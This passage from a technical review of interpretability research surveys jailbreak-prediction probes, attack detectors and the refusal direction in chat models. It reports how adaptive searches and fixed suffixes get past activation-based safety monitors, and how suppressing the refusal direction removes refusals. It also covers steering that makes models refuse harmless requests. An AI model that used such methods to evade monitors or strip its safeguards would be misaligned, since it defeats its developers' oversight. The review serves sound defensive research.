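At a threshold of 70 percent, the standard model needs 512 edges and the robust one needs 1,000. At 85 percent, both need 1,000. At 90 percent, the standard model needs 4,000 and the robust one still needs 1,000, and at 95 percent they need 16,000 and 2,000 respectively. The conclusion therefore reverses as the threshold rises. A small set of edges recovers more of the standard model's behaviour than of the robust model's, but the last part of the standard model's behaviour is spread over thousands of weak edges.

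Elimadi sets 85 percent faithfulness as the minimum for a circuit and concludes that robust models have much smaller circuits when high faithfulness is required. The direction of this result is well supported, but its size is less certain. At a threshold of 95 percent, the standard model needs 16,000 edges. The robust model first reaches that threshold with 2,000 edges, an eightfold advantage, but falls back to 92 percent with 4,000. If a circuit also has to stay above the threshold as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and the advantage is twofold. The advantage is also twofold at a threshold of 98 percent, where the standard model needs 16,000 edges and the robust model needs 8,000. A circuit with 16,000 edges contains half of the standard model's graph and explains little.

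The four robust models that passed the masking check all needed fewer edges than the standard model at 90 and 95 percent. However, all four comparisons use the same standard model, and Elimadi did not measure how much circuit size varies between standard training runs. A second pair of models, trained on a different web text dataset, is a more independent check. In that pair, the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000 edges, and the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. Each measurement used one set of 200 prompts.

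On the other task, completing a year with a later one, the robust model also had the smaller circuit at 95 percent (2,000 edges against 8,000). But adversarial training had lowered the model's score on this task from 0.671 to 0.442, so the smaller circuit may simply reflect a weaker ability. A second method of ranking edges performed badly on both models, perhaps because of an implementation error, so the finding depends on one method.

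### Layers, widths, attacks and sizes tested so far

The SAE studies of trained networks cover these settings:

| Study | Layers | SAE width relative to layer | Training attack | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis | Four stages | 8 times | L2, several sizes | ResNet-18 |
| Bereska and colleagues | Early to late | 4 times | PGD, three strengths | Small networks, ResNet-18 at four widths |
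| Elimadi | Input to block 8 | 16 times | L2 on token vectors, six variants | GPT-2 Small |

Each study compared robust and standard models at only one relative SAE width. In a separate test, Bereska and colleagues varied the width and found that, with a weak sparsity penalty, the feature count kept growing as the SAE got wider. A gap as small as 2.65 percent might therefore change with a wider SAE. Researchers have tested attack strength more than attack type, and the language models were adversarially trained only against the attack on token vectors.

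Researchers have studied layers well in image networks but very little in language models. Elimadi's variance measure covers all of GPT-2's blocks, but the study reports only their average and the value at the SAE's layer, so individual blocks could have changed in the opposite direction. The largest gap is in model size. Bereska and colleagues found that extra width could turn a loss of features into a gain, so GPT-2 Small is a poor guide to models with billions of parameters, which they leave to future work.

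Elimadi plans to release the trained models and SAEs. Other groups could then examine the remaining blocks and try wider SAEs without repeating the adversarial training. They could also test whether one-token edits still replace most of the reported concepts when the underlying model is robust.

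## Jailbreak and attack detectors on other layers and unseen attacks

If a model's activations differ between attacks and ordinary inputs, developers can also use a small detector that reads them to flag attacks without retraining the model, perhaps before it produces any output. To stop real attackers, the detector also has to work on attacks its developers have never seen. Published results on unseen attacks range from worse than guessing to nearly perfect.

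### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts in total, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. They ran the prompts on five open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. The HarmBench classifier judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

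Their probes predict whether a jailbreak attempt will succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. They compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones, an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer. In the main experiments, each probe received the activations averaged over all layers. The training and test prompts came from the same jailbreak methods, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy was over 80 percent for both Llama models and for Mistral, and at least 70 percent for Gemma and Qwen.

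These figures may overstate how well the probes predict whether an individual prompt will succeed, because some methods succeed far more often than others. On Mistral's model, the median method worked 26 percent of the time and the best one more than 90 percent. Suppose method A works on 90 of 100 requests and method B on 10 of 100. A probe that only identifies the method, and predicts success for A and failure for B, is right 90 percent of the time. But it can't predict which prompts using method A will fail, and it has no basis for predictions about a third method.

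### From one layer to another

Kirch and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each layer and tested it on every other layer. Probes were accurate on nearby layers, and their accuracy fell smoothly with distance. They did better on layers after their own than on layers before it. Non-linear probes stayed accurate over longer distances than linear ones.

The smooth decline is what one would expect from the residual stream, because each layer only adds to the vector. For a linear probe with weights w and offset b, trained at layer i and used at a later layer j,

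$$w \cdot h_j + b = (w \cdot h_i + b) + w \cdot (h_j - h_i)$$

The score at the new layer is the old score plus what the layers in between added. If a prompt scores 2.0 at layer i and each later layer lowers the score by 0.3, the score is still positive after six layers but turns negative after seven, which flips the prediction. This additive structure may also explain why probes work better on deeper layers, which can still contain what the model encoded earlier.

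A layer may contain information that predicts jailbreak success even if a probe trained on another layer does badly there. Probes trained directly on deeper layers were slightly more accurate than those trained on early ones. The finding that activations predict jailbreak success therefore carries over to other layers much better than any single trained probe does, so a developer who moves a monitor to another layer should retrain it.

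A retrained probe may still detect something other than its intended target. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested two linear probes, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. As a check, they measured how well each probe separated two collections of harmless prompts from each other.

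| Comparison | Early-layer probe, AUROC | Middle-layer probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| Two harmless collections | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing two kinds of harmless text than at detecting harm, so Alotaibi and Ahmed call it substantially a topic detector. The middle-layer probe did detect harm, but its score also depended on the kind of text, which made its threshold unreliable. A threshold set to block about 1 percent of a general collection of instructions blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in the benchmark.

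### Jailbreak methods held out of training

Kirch and colleagues tested their probes on unseen attacks. They trained on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each method. Mean accuracy was typically under 70 percent and often worse than random guessing. Only a few probes exceeded 80 percent. Both linear and non-linear probes generalized poorly.

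Mistral's model was an exception, with all types of probe consistently more accurate on held-out methods than they were on the other models. Kirch and colleagues note that this model has had no explicit safety fine-tuning, so jailbreaks may have fewer different obstacles to overcome. The probes also had more successful jailbreaks to learn from. The best method for each model worked on 14 percent of requests, or about 42 of 300, on Llama 3.2 3B and on more than 270 on Mistral's model. The study does not separate these explanations.

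Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt and that no single universal direction underlies them all. Their results fit this conclusion, but a probe that had mainly learned to recognise attack methods would also fail on a new method, even if all jailbreaks worked the same way inside the model. Such a probe should score around 50 percent on a balanced test set. Accuracy well below that suggests that the probe relies on something that correlated with success in the training methods but correlates with failure in the new one.

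Training on equal numbers of successes and failures *within* each method would reduce the influence of method recognition. The method would then not predict the outcome, so the probe would have to find differences between prompts that use the same method. If it still failed on new methods, the case for distinct mechanisms would be stronger. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

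### Changing the activations

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the features behind these predictions also influence the outcome. While a model processed 100 plain harmful requests from another collection, they shifted the activations in its middle layer towards values for which a probe predicted either success or failure. They kept only changes that left the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, about the same.

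Steering with the MLP probe worked best in both directions. Pushing models towards jailbreak success nearly doubled their compliance rate, and pushing them towards failure reduced compliance at least as well as a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. So the MLP probe was sensitive to something that affects compliance, although probes of the same design predicted poorly for unseen jailbreak methods.

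The intervention worked on requests that contained no jailbreak. This is a kind of carrying over, but it also means the result does not show that jailbreaks succeed by changing this feature. A more direct test would hold the feature at its normal value while the model processes a jailbreak and check whether the jailbreak still works. If holding the feature fixed stopped some jailbreak methods and not others, that would be much better evidence for separate mechanisms than low probe accuracy.

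### An entropy trend that reverses in Gemma

Some detectors avoid training altogether by looking for a fixed pattern in the activations. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to predict the next token there. This gives a probability p(v) for every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy at token position t,

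$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v)$$

is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens and low when the layer strongly favours a few. They then measured whether entropy rises or falls over the course of the prompt. Kendall's τ, one of their measures, compares every pair of positions and is the number of pairs in which entropy rises, minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total. For entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, one pair rises and five fall, so τ is −4/6, or about −0.67.

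The table gives the AUROC of τ for distinguishing harmful prompts in three benchmarks from harmless prompts. The harmless prompts come from two collections of ordinary requests in the middle columns and from JailbreakBench in the last column. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones in form.

| Model | Direction that marks harm | About 69% of the way through | Final layer | JailbreakBench, at 69% |
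|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Falling | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | Falling | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7b | Rising | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.320 |

At the intermediate layer, the trend separates the prompts about equally well in all three models. But the researchers had to estimate its direction for each model, and in Gemma it is the reverse of the other two. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so a detector copied from Llama to Gemma without changing the direction would have an AUROC of about 0.20.

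Nikolenko and colleagues also report that the signal weakens at the final layer. It drops below chance in Gemma but falls by less than 0.01 in Qwen3, so how the signal changes with depth also varies between models.

The last column is a more serious problem for a monitor. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts look *more* harmful than the harmful prompts in all three models. Nikolenko and colleagues infer that the trend reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. The harmful prompts were also mostly plain requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the researchers did not check whether the models complied with them, so the study provides little evidence about jailbreaks that succeed.

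The middle-layer probe on Vicuna reached its AUROC of 0.933 on the same benchmark. The models and harmful prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that activations can contain information about harm that the entropy trend misses.

### Near-perfect detection of related attacks

Reported results on unseen attacks are much better for detectors of altered images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, adapted CLIP to distinguish clean photographs of faces from attacked ones. They trained the detector on one of eight attacks at a time and tested it on all eight. Accuracy was above 97 percent in 59 of the 64 combinations of training and test attacks.

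Accuracy overstates how well this detector works, because most of the test images were attacked. Judging from the published scores, only about 7 percent were clean, so a detector that always answered "attacked" would be about 93 percent accurate. Macro-F1 is more informative because it averages a score for clean images and a score for attacked ones, each combining false alarms and misses. Always answering "attacked" would give a macro-F1 of about 48 percent. The table shows the scores for four of the attacks.

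| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | TIFGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8 | 99.2 | 94.4 | 84.4 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 89.1 |
| TIFGSM | 94.6 | 94.2 | 99.2 | 96.7 |
| TIPIM | 95.8 | 93.5 | 97.5 | 98.1 |

All eight attacks use gradients to make small changes to pixels. A detector trained on either FGSM or PGD, its multi-step version, works almost perfectly on the other, and training on either TIFGSM or TIPIM also works well on the other. Scores are lower when the detector is trained on an attack from one pair and tested on an attack from the other. The lowest score, 84.4, means the detector missed roughly 6 percent of the TIPIM images, compared with almost none of the FGSM images it had trained on.

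These results are good evidence that detection carries over between closely related attacks, but they provide little evidence about patches, rotations or other kinds of change. Even the ranking of the eight attacks by difficulty is uncertain, since the detector trained on FGSM scored 98.8 on TIPIM when Zhang and colleagues used a different perturbation size.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, which detects attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. It uses SAEs trained on the activations of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as it processed ordinary images. The researchers used a small set of attacked images to select the 256 latents whose activity increased most compared with clean images. SAEgis flags an image if unusually many of these latents are active. The threshold is set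 to wrongly flag about 2 percent of clean images.

To test SAEgis on unseen attacks, the researchers selected the latents using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested them on two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table gives the range of recall (the share of attacked images the detector caught) across both newer attacks and three image collections.

| Place of the SAE | Recall on the newer attacks (%) |
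|---|---|
| Projection from the vision part into the language model | 28–58 |
| First block of the vision part | 83–98 |
| Three places combined | 90–99 |

The result depends heavily on the layer. At the projection, the same detector caught 79 to 95 percent of the newer attacks when those attacks supplied the latents, so testing only that layer would have suggested that detection does not carry over. The researchers suspect that the fine pixel patterns picked up by the first block are similar across attacks, while the broader changes that reach the projection differ.

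The success of the combined version is less general than it looks. M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated almost the same latents, so testing on both adds little to testing on one. Although the researchers did not use FOA-Attack to select the latents, they did use it to tune the detector, in the preliminary experiment that led them to choose the three layers and the number of latents.

This result did not require the SAE either. A simpler detector that compared the model's ordinary activations at the same three places caught 88 to 100 percent of the newer attacks. The SAE helped more when the kind of image changed, for example to medical scans. With latents selected on one image collection and tested on another, the combined SAE detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged 93 percent, compared with 71 percent for the simpler detector.

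### A wider range of image attacks

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar et al., 2026) tests a detector on a more varied set of attacks, including patches, rotations, blur and changes to single pixels. The detector compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the network's own embedding, the vector it computes for the image, where a successful attack moves the image towards the wrong class. The other uses a version of the image with every pixel value rounded to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret key. An attack should disturb the two neighbourhoods differently.

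The detector was over 95 percent accurate on 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7 percent accurate on the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues explain that blur distorts both spaces in similar ways, which leaves less of a mismatch to detect. If they are right, the detector should also have trouble with other smooth changes, which could be tested.

The method also worked on two very different networks. On six attacks, its F1 score was 0.95 to 0.98 for the convolutional ResNet-18 and 0.93 to 0.98 for a vision transformer. The detector relies on each network's own embedding, so these results don't show that a detector built for one network would work on the other.

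It is less clear whether the figures hold for unseen attacks. The classifier that makes the final decision is trained on labelled clean and attacked images. If those examples covered the same 13 attacks, the high accuracy shows that one method can handle many known attacks. Showing that it can handle new ones would require a separate test that leaves whole kinds of attack out of the classifier's training.

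### Altered inputs and successful jailbreaks

The similarity of the attacks probably explains part of the gap between the image detectors and the jailbreak probes. The spam filter showed a similar pattern, as it handled most held-out edits but did poorly on look-alike characters. But the image detectors and jailbreak probes also performed different tasks.

An image detector has to decide whether someone has altered an image, even if the alteration fails to fool the model, so it can use any trace the alteration leaves. Kirch and colleagues' probes instead had to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. All the prompts in their held-out test used the same method, so recognizing that method didn't help.

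Suppose a detector flags every prompt that uses a new jailbreak method and no ordinary prompt. It would be 100 percent accurate in a test like those for images, but only 50 percent accurate on a balanced set of successful and failed attempts with that method, because it would flag them all. The low accuracy of the jailbreak probes therefore does not rule out a text detector that recognises unseen jailbreak attempts, though the probe experiment gives no evidence that one exists. The image results, in turn, do not show that a detector can predict which attacks will succeed.

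The difference in targets may also explain why the best layers differ. SAEgis detected new attacks best at the first block, and pixel noise is already present when an image enters the network. Probes for jailbreak success became slightly more accurate with depth, and whether a model will comply depends on how it interprets the request. A layer that works well for one kind of detector is therefore a poor guide to the best layer for the other.

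Detecting any alteration appeals to developers because they do not have to predict how the model will respond. Alteration is easier to define for images than for text, because an attacked photograph has an unaltered original, whereas a strange prompt may be how someone chose to write. A detector that blocks unusual wording would also block harmless users, much as the middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked a quarter of the harmless benchmark prompts.

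### Attackers who adapt to the detector

An unseen attack may have been designed without knowledge of the detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their probes against both this kind of attack and an adaptive one, on Vicuna and on Llama 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily than Vicuna. They used 100 plain harmful requests, the same requests with a fixed suffix prepared in advance, and adaptive prompts from an automated search that took the probe into account.

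| Prompts | Vicuna, early layer: blocked (%) | Vicuna, middle layer: blocked (%) | Llama 2, early layer: blocked (%) | Llama 2, middle layer: blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 21 | 89 | 44 | 94 |
| With the fixed suffix | 0 | 22 | 0 | 93 |
| Adaptively attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

On Vicuna, the middle-layer probe caught 89 of the 100 plain requests but none of the 300 prompts from three runs of the adaptive search. Its good AUROC on plain requests did not predict this failure. The fixed suffix alone reduced the block rate to 22 percent, so adaptation was not the only cause. The same suffix made almost no difference on Llama 2, so even the probe's resistance to an attack not designed to evade it did not carry over between the two models.

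The probe probably gave Llama 2 little protection, despite the 49 percent. In the run that Alotaibi and Ahmed examined, it blocked 48 prompts, but only one attack succeeded when they tried the same 48 requests with no safeguard in place. The probe had mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. A detector can therefore have a high block rate because it blocks prompts the model would have refused, so a developer needs to measure how many harmful replies the detector prevents.

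By that measure, the middle-layer probe gave Vicuna almost no protection. The adaptive search succeeded in 73 percent of cases with the probe and 74 percent without it. The probe also failed against a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts. That attack had far fewer tries and succeeded in 21 percent of cases with the probe and 22 percent without it.

Kaul and colleagues' image detector did much better under adaptive attack. Its accuracy was 84 to 90 percent on three image datasets, against an attacker who knew everything about the detector except the secret key. Its error rate was therefore 10 to 16 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent on most ordinary attacks, so the adaptive attack weakened the detector considerably but did not defeat it. These figures depend on the key staying secret and on the strength of the attack, which the detector's own developers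 designed. Nasr and colleagues' retests of jailbreak defences give some reason for caution about such tests. The studies of SAEgis and of the face detector include no adaptive attack, so their near-perfect scores apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

A safeguard's success against one adaptive attack is also limited evidence that it will stop others. Besides the probes, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model, a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Of their seven safeguards, only the guard model greatly reduced the success rate of the first search on Vicuna, from 74 to 3 percent. When the attacker was the language model that rewrote its own prompts, 19 percent of attacks succeeded against the guard model, compared with 22 percent with no safeguard. That attack used about one thirtieth as many tries per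 request, so a longer search cannot explain its greater success against the guard model.

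## The refusal direction across models and kinds of refusal

Kirch and colleagues trained their jailbreak probes on examples to find relevant patterns in the activations. A simpler method is to average the activations for each of two groups of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have used this method to look for a direction in activation space that controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

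People often sum up the best-known result as "refusal is a single direction". This can mean that each chat model has a direction that strongly affects refusal, that one direction mediates every kind of refusal within a model, or that nothing else in the model mediates refusal. The evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

### A difference between two averages

Let H be a set of harmful prompts, B a set of harmless ones and h(x) the activation at a chosen layer and token for prompt x. The difference of means is

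$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmless prompts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1), and two harmful prompts give (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average (4, 5). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction scaled to length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

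The activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along this direction. Adding r turns it into (5, 5), which scores 7.0, close to the scores of the harmful prompts. Researchers steer a model in this way to test whether the direction affects what the model writes.

The vector r captures everything that differs on average between the two groups. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so r mixes the harmfulness of the request with the decision to refuse it.

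### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate vector for each pair of layer and template token, using the template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates.

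To choose one, they measured how much each candidate affected refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They rejected candidates that did not cause refusals when added, or that noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts when suppressed. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector may encode the first word of a typical refusal, such as "I", instead of the decision to refuse.

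Adding the chosen vector made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. The researchers therefore call the direction sufficient and necessary for refusal.

The finding held in all 13 models, but the researchers computed a new vector for each one. They describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They kept only the best candidate, so the result does not mean that any layer would work. In a later test on Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token met the selection criteria.

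### Concept cones and representational independence

That later test comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of relying on averages, they used gradient descent to search for vectors that affect refusal but barely change the answers to harmless prompts. They also looked for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the cone they span is

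$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The researchers wanted every vector in the cone to affect refusal, and checked this with 256 random vectors from each cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in seven models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

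Adding dimensions to a cone made its weakest vectors less effective. Among Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, this decline was slower in the larger ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions because their activation vectors are longer, with 5,120 entries in the largest model and 1,536 in the smallest. But they compared sizes in only this family, and its models differ in more than vector length.

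A cone of refusal directions is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same direction, so adding any of them also adds some of that direction. Even two perpendicular directions can interact, since later layers transform the whole activation. When the researchers blocked a direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the difference of means became weaker in later layers, and blocking the difference of means likewise weakened the perpendicular direction.

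They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Let h_ℓ be the normal activation at layer ℓ, and h_ℓ^(−μ) the activation when direction μ is blocked. Directions λ and μ are independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(h_\ell, \lambda) = \cos\big(h_\ell^{(-\mu)}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, \mu) = \cos\big(h_\ell^{(-\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

Two refusal directions are independent only if blocking one does not change how strongly the model expresses the other. The researchers added a penalty for violations to their search and found several directions that came close to meeting this condition. Each affected refusal much more than a random vector did, although the effect shrank with each further direction. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several of these directions together had a larger effect than intervening on one. Combining difference-of-means vectors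 from different layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions probably capture different parts of the refusal process.

The search required every direction to produce the same example replies, which the researchers had generated with the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. It is also uncertain whether models use these directions on ordinary prompts. The researchers showed that input text can weaken one of them, but they used a suffix they had optimised to do so.

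### Eleven kinds of refusal

Both studies focused on harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request. Seven concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person ("humanizing" requests).

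One of the seven is supposed to represent refusals of harmless prompts, but the paper's appendix describes its refused prompts as unsafe, which would make it an ordinary safety category.

Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions. They publish the pairwise values only for Gemma 2 9B. These range from −0.06 to 0.92, with a median of 0.57. Only 18 of the 55 pairs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, while 26 are higher. The average is 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the other four and 0.42 between the two groups.

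When the researchers recomputed a direction from new prompts in the same category, its average cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.95, so noise from small samples alone does not explain these differences.

Whether a cosine of 0.5 indicates a shared refusal mechanism is less clear. For ten of the eleven categories, the researchers subtracted an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. In the two-number example, suppose incomplete requests have an average activation of (6, 1). Subtracting the harmless average gives (5, 0), whose cosine with (3, 4) is 15/25, or 0.6. If the harmless average and two refusal averages are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two differences from the harmless average have a cosine of exactly 0.5. A value near 0.5 can therefore arise without any special link between two kinds of refusal. The grouping of the categories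 is better evidence of structure.

In another comparison on Gemma, Joad and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by computing a direction from harmless prompts alone, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. This direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the usual one, which is computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. The usual direction may therefore reflect the harmfulness of a request at least as much as a general tendency to refuse, as Arditi and colleagues had suspected.

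### Different directions, similar behaviour

Although the eleven directions differ geometrically, steering with almost any of them made the models refuse more. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob. On Gemma, at a steering strength of 100, every direction made the model refuse nearly every prompt, harmful or not, so the directions' effects could hardly differ at that strength. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused at this and lower strengths.

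| Steering strength | Seven safety directions (%) | Four other directions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29 | 20–24 |
| 30 | 56–82 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 96–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

The figures at strength 10 do not fit the paper's statement that the unsteered model refused half of these prompts, so the effect of weak steering is unclear. Comparisons between directions at the same strength do not depend on that baseline, and they show that the non-safety directions need more strength to have the same effect. Joad and colleagues describe the near-identical behaviour as a limit reached at high strength.

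Overlap between the directions could explain much of this. Moving 60 units along a direction that has a cosine of 0.42 with a safety direction also moves the activation about 25 units along the safety direction. The safety directions at strength 30 had roughly similar effects to the other directions at strength 60. Researchers could test this explanation by steering with only the part of each non-safety direction that is perpendicular to the safety directions.

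Steering did not work equally well in every model. On Qwen-7B-Chat, steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced refusal rates of 50 percent on harmful prompts and 47 percent on harmless ones, about the same as the stated baseline. Each of the other ten directions raised both rates to at least 90 percent.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. The seven safety directions produced mainly safety-based refusals in all three models. The next table gives the most common type of reply for the other four directions, based on 25 harmful prompts each.

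| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing requests | Lack of ability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Indeterminate requests | Lack of ability (92%) | Safety (48%) | Lack of ability (80%) |
| Unsupported requests | Lack of ability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Lack of ability (84%) |

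The reasons match the categories well on Gemma. On Llama, the most common reply is different in three of the four rows, so this match carries over less reliably than the general increase in refusals.

The subject of the prompts might have caused some of these differences in style, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping their topics. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the new direction raised the number of ability-based refusals on Gemma from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced smaller gains of 4 to 7 replies, and two had no measurable effect. They compared these numbers with the unsteered model, but comparing them with steering along the original direction would better isolate the effect of the rewriting.

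### Shared and category-specific latents

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar behaviour to a core of SAE latents shared by all kinds of refusal, plus a tail of latents found in only some kinds. They scored each latent by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it fires, minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it does. Steering along the average decoder vector of the ten highest-scoring latents in a category also raised refusals, while steering with random latents had a much weaker effect.

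To measure how much the categories overlap, they listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of Gemma's 16,384 latents for each category and report that all eleven lists have 878 to 893 latents in common, depending on the layer. This cannot be right, because the number common to all eleven lists cannot exceed the smallest overlap between any two, which is 787 at layer 9, 767 at layer 20 and 731 at layer 31.

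Even the corrected overlap looks very large compared with the 61 or so latents that two random lists would share, but it may be inflated. SAEs like this one usually have at most a few hundred latents active at once, and the researchers read it at the same template token in every prompt. If fewer than 1,000 latents score above zero, tied latents fill the rest of each list, and a program may pick the same ones every time. The seven high-ranking latents that the researchers describe as common to all settings are better evidence of a shared core, though a much smaller one.

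The labels of these latents also depend on the data. Latent 550 was labeled "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data and "Unsupported modality request" on prompts about missing abilities. Many category-specific latents seem to describe the subject of a request, such as drawing a portrait or transcribing audio, rather than a style of refusing. An SAE trained with another seed could divide the same activations differently, so the distinction between core and tail needs to be tested on retrained SAEs.

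### Three meanings of "a single direction"

The evidence is strongest for the claim that each chat model has a direction that strongly affects refusal. The three studies tested 19 different models between them and found such a direction in every one. All 19 are open models with at most 72 billion parameters, released no later than 2024. Arditi and colleagues caution that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

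One direction accounts for many, but not all, of the refusals within a model. Steering suggests that different kinds of refusal share a component, and Joad and colleagues also tested whether existing refusals depend on a safety direction. When they blocked that direction, Gemma still refused 34 to 45 percent of the non-safety requests it had refused before, but at most 15 percent of the safety-related ones. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore depended on the safety direction, while the rest had some other basis.

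Results of this kind vary with the choice of prompts. In another of their experiments, blocking a direction computed from any single category stopped at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals, even though one category was general safety. On Qwen, it stopped anywhere from almost none to most refusals, depending on the category. Showing that adding a direction causes refusals is therefore weak evidence of how much a model's normal refusals depend on it.

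The claim that nothing else mediates refusal has the least support. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions, which is evidence against it despite the limits of their search. The 2024 experiments do not support it either, because showing that one part of a process is necessary does not rule out other necessary parts.

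## Attention heads and interpretability methods in other models

The refusal directions in 13 chat models are all different vectors, but they have similar effects on behaviour. A claim that two models contain the same mechanism can require more than similar effects, such as the responsible parts being at the same depth or working together in the same way. Such claims are hardest to assess when the second model isn't a transformer and lacks the parts that researchers studied in the first.

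### Five kinds of correspondence

For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from them in those proportions. A layer has several heads, and researchers identify each by its layer and number. Nothing in training favours head 1 over head 5 for a particular job, so the numbering is arbitrary and a list of head numbers describes only one trained model.

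Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond. He took the idea from neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by features such as their function, connections and activity over time.

Induction heads are his main example. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At the position of "Potter", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Potter" and makes it a more likely next token.

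| Kind of correspondence | What two models share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A part that does the same job | Heads with this job appear in models of various sizes |
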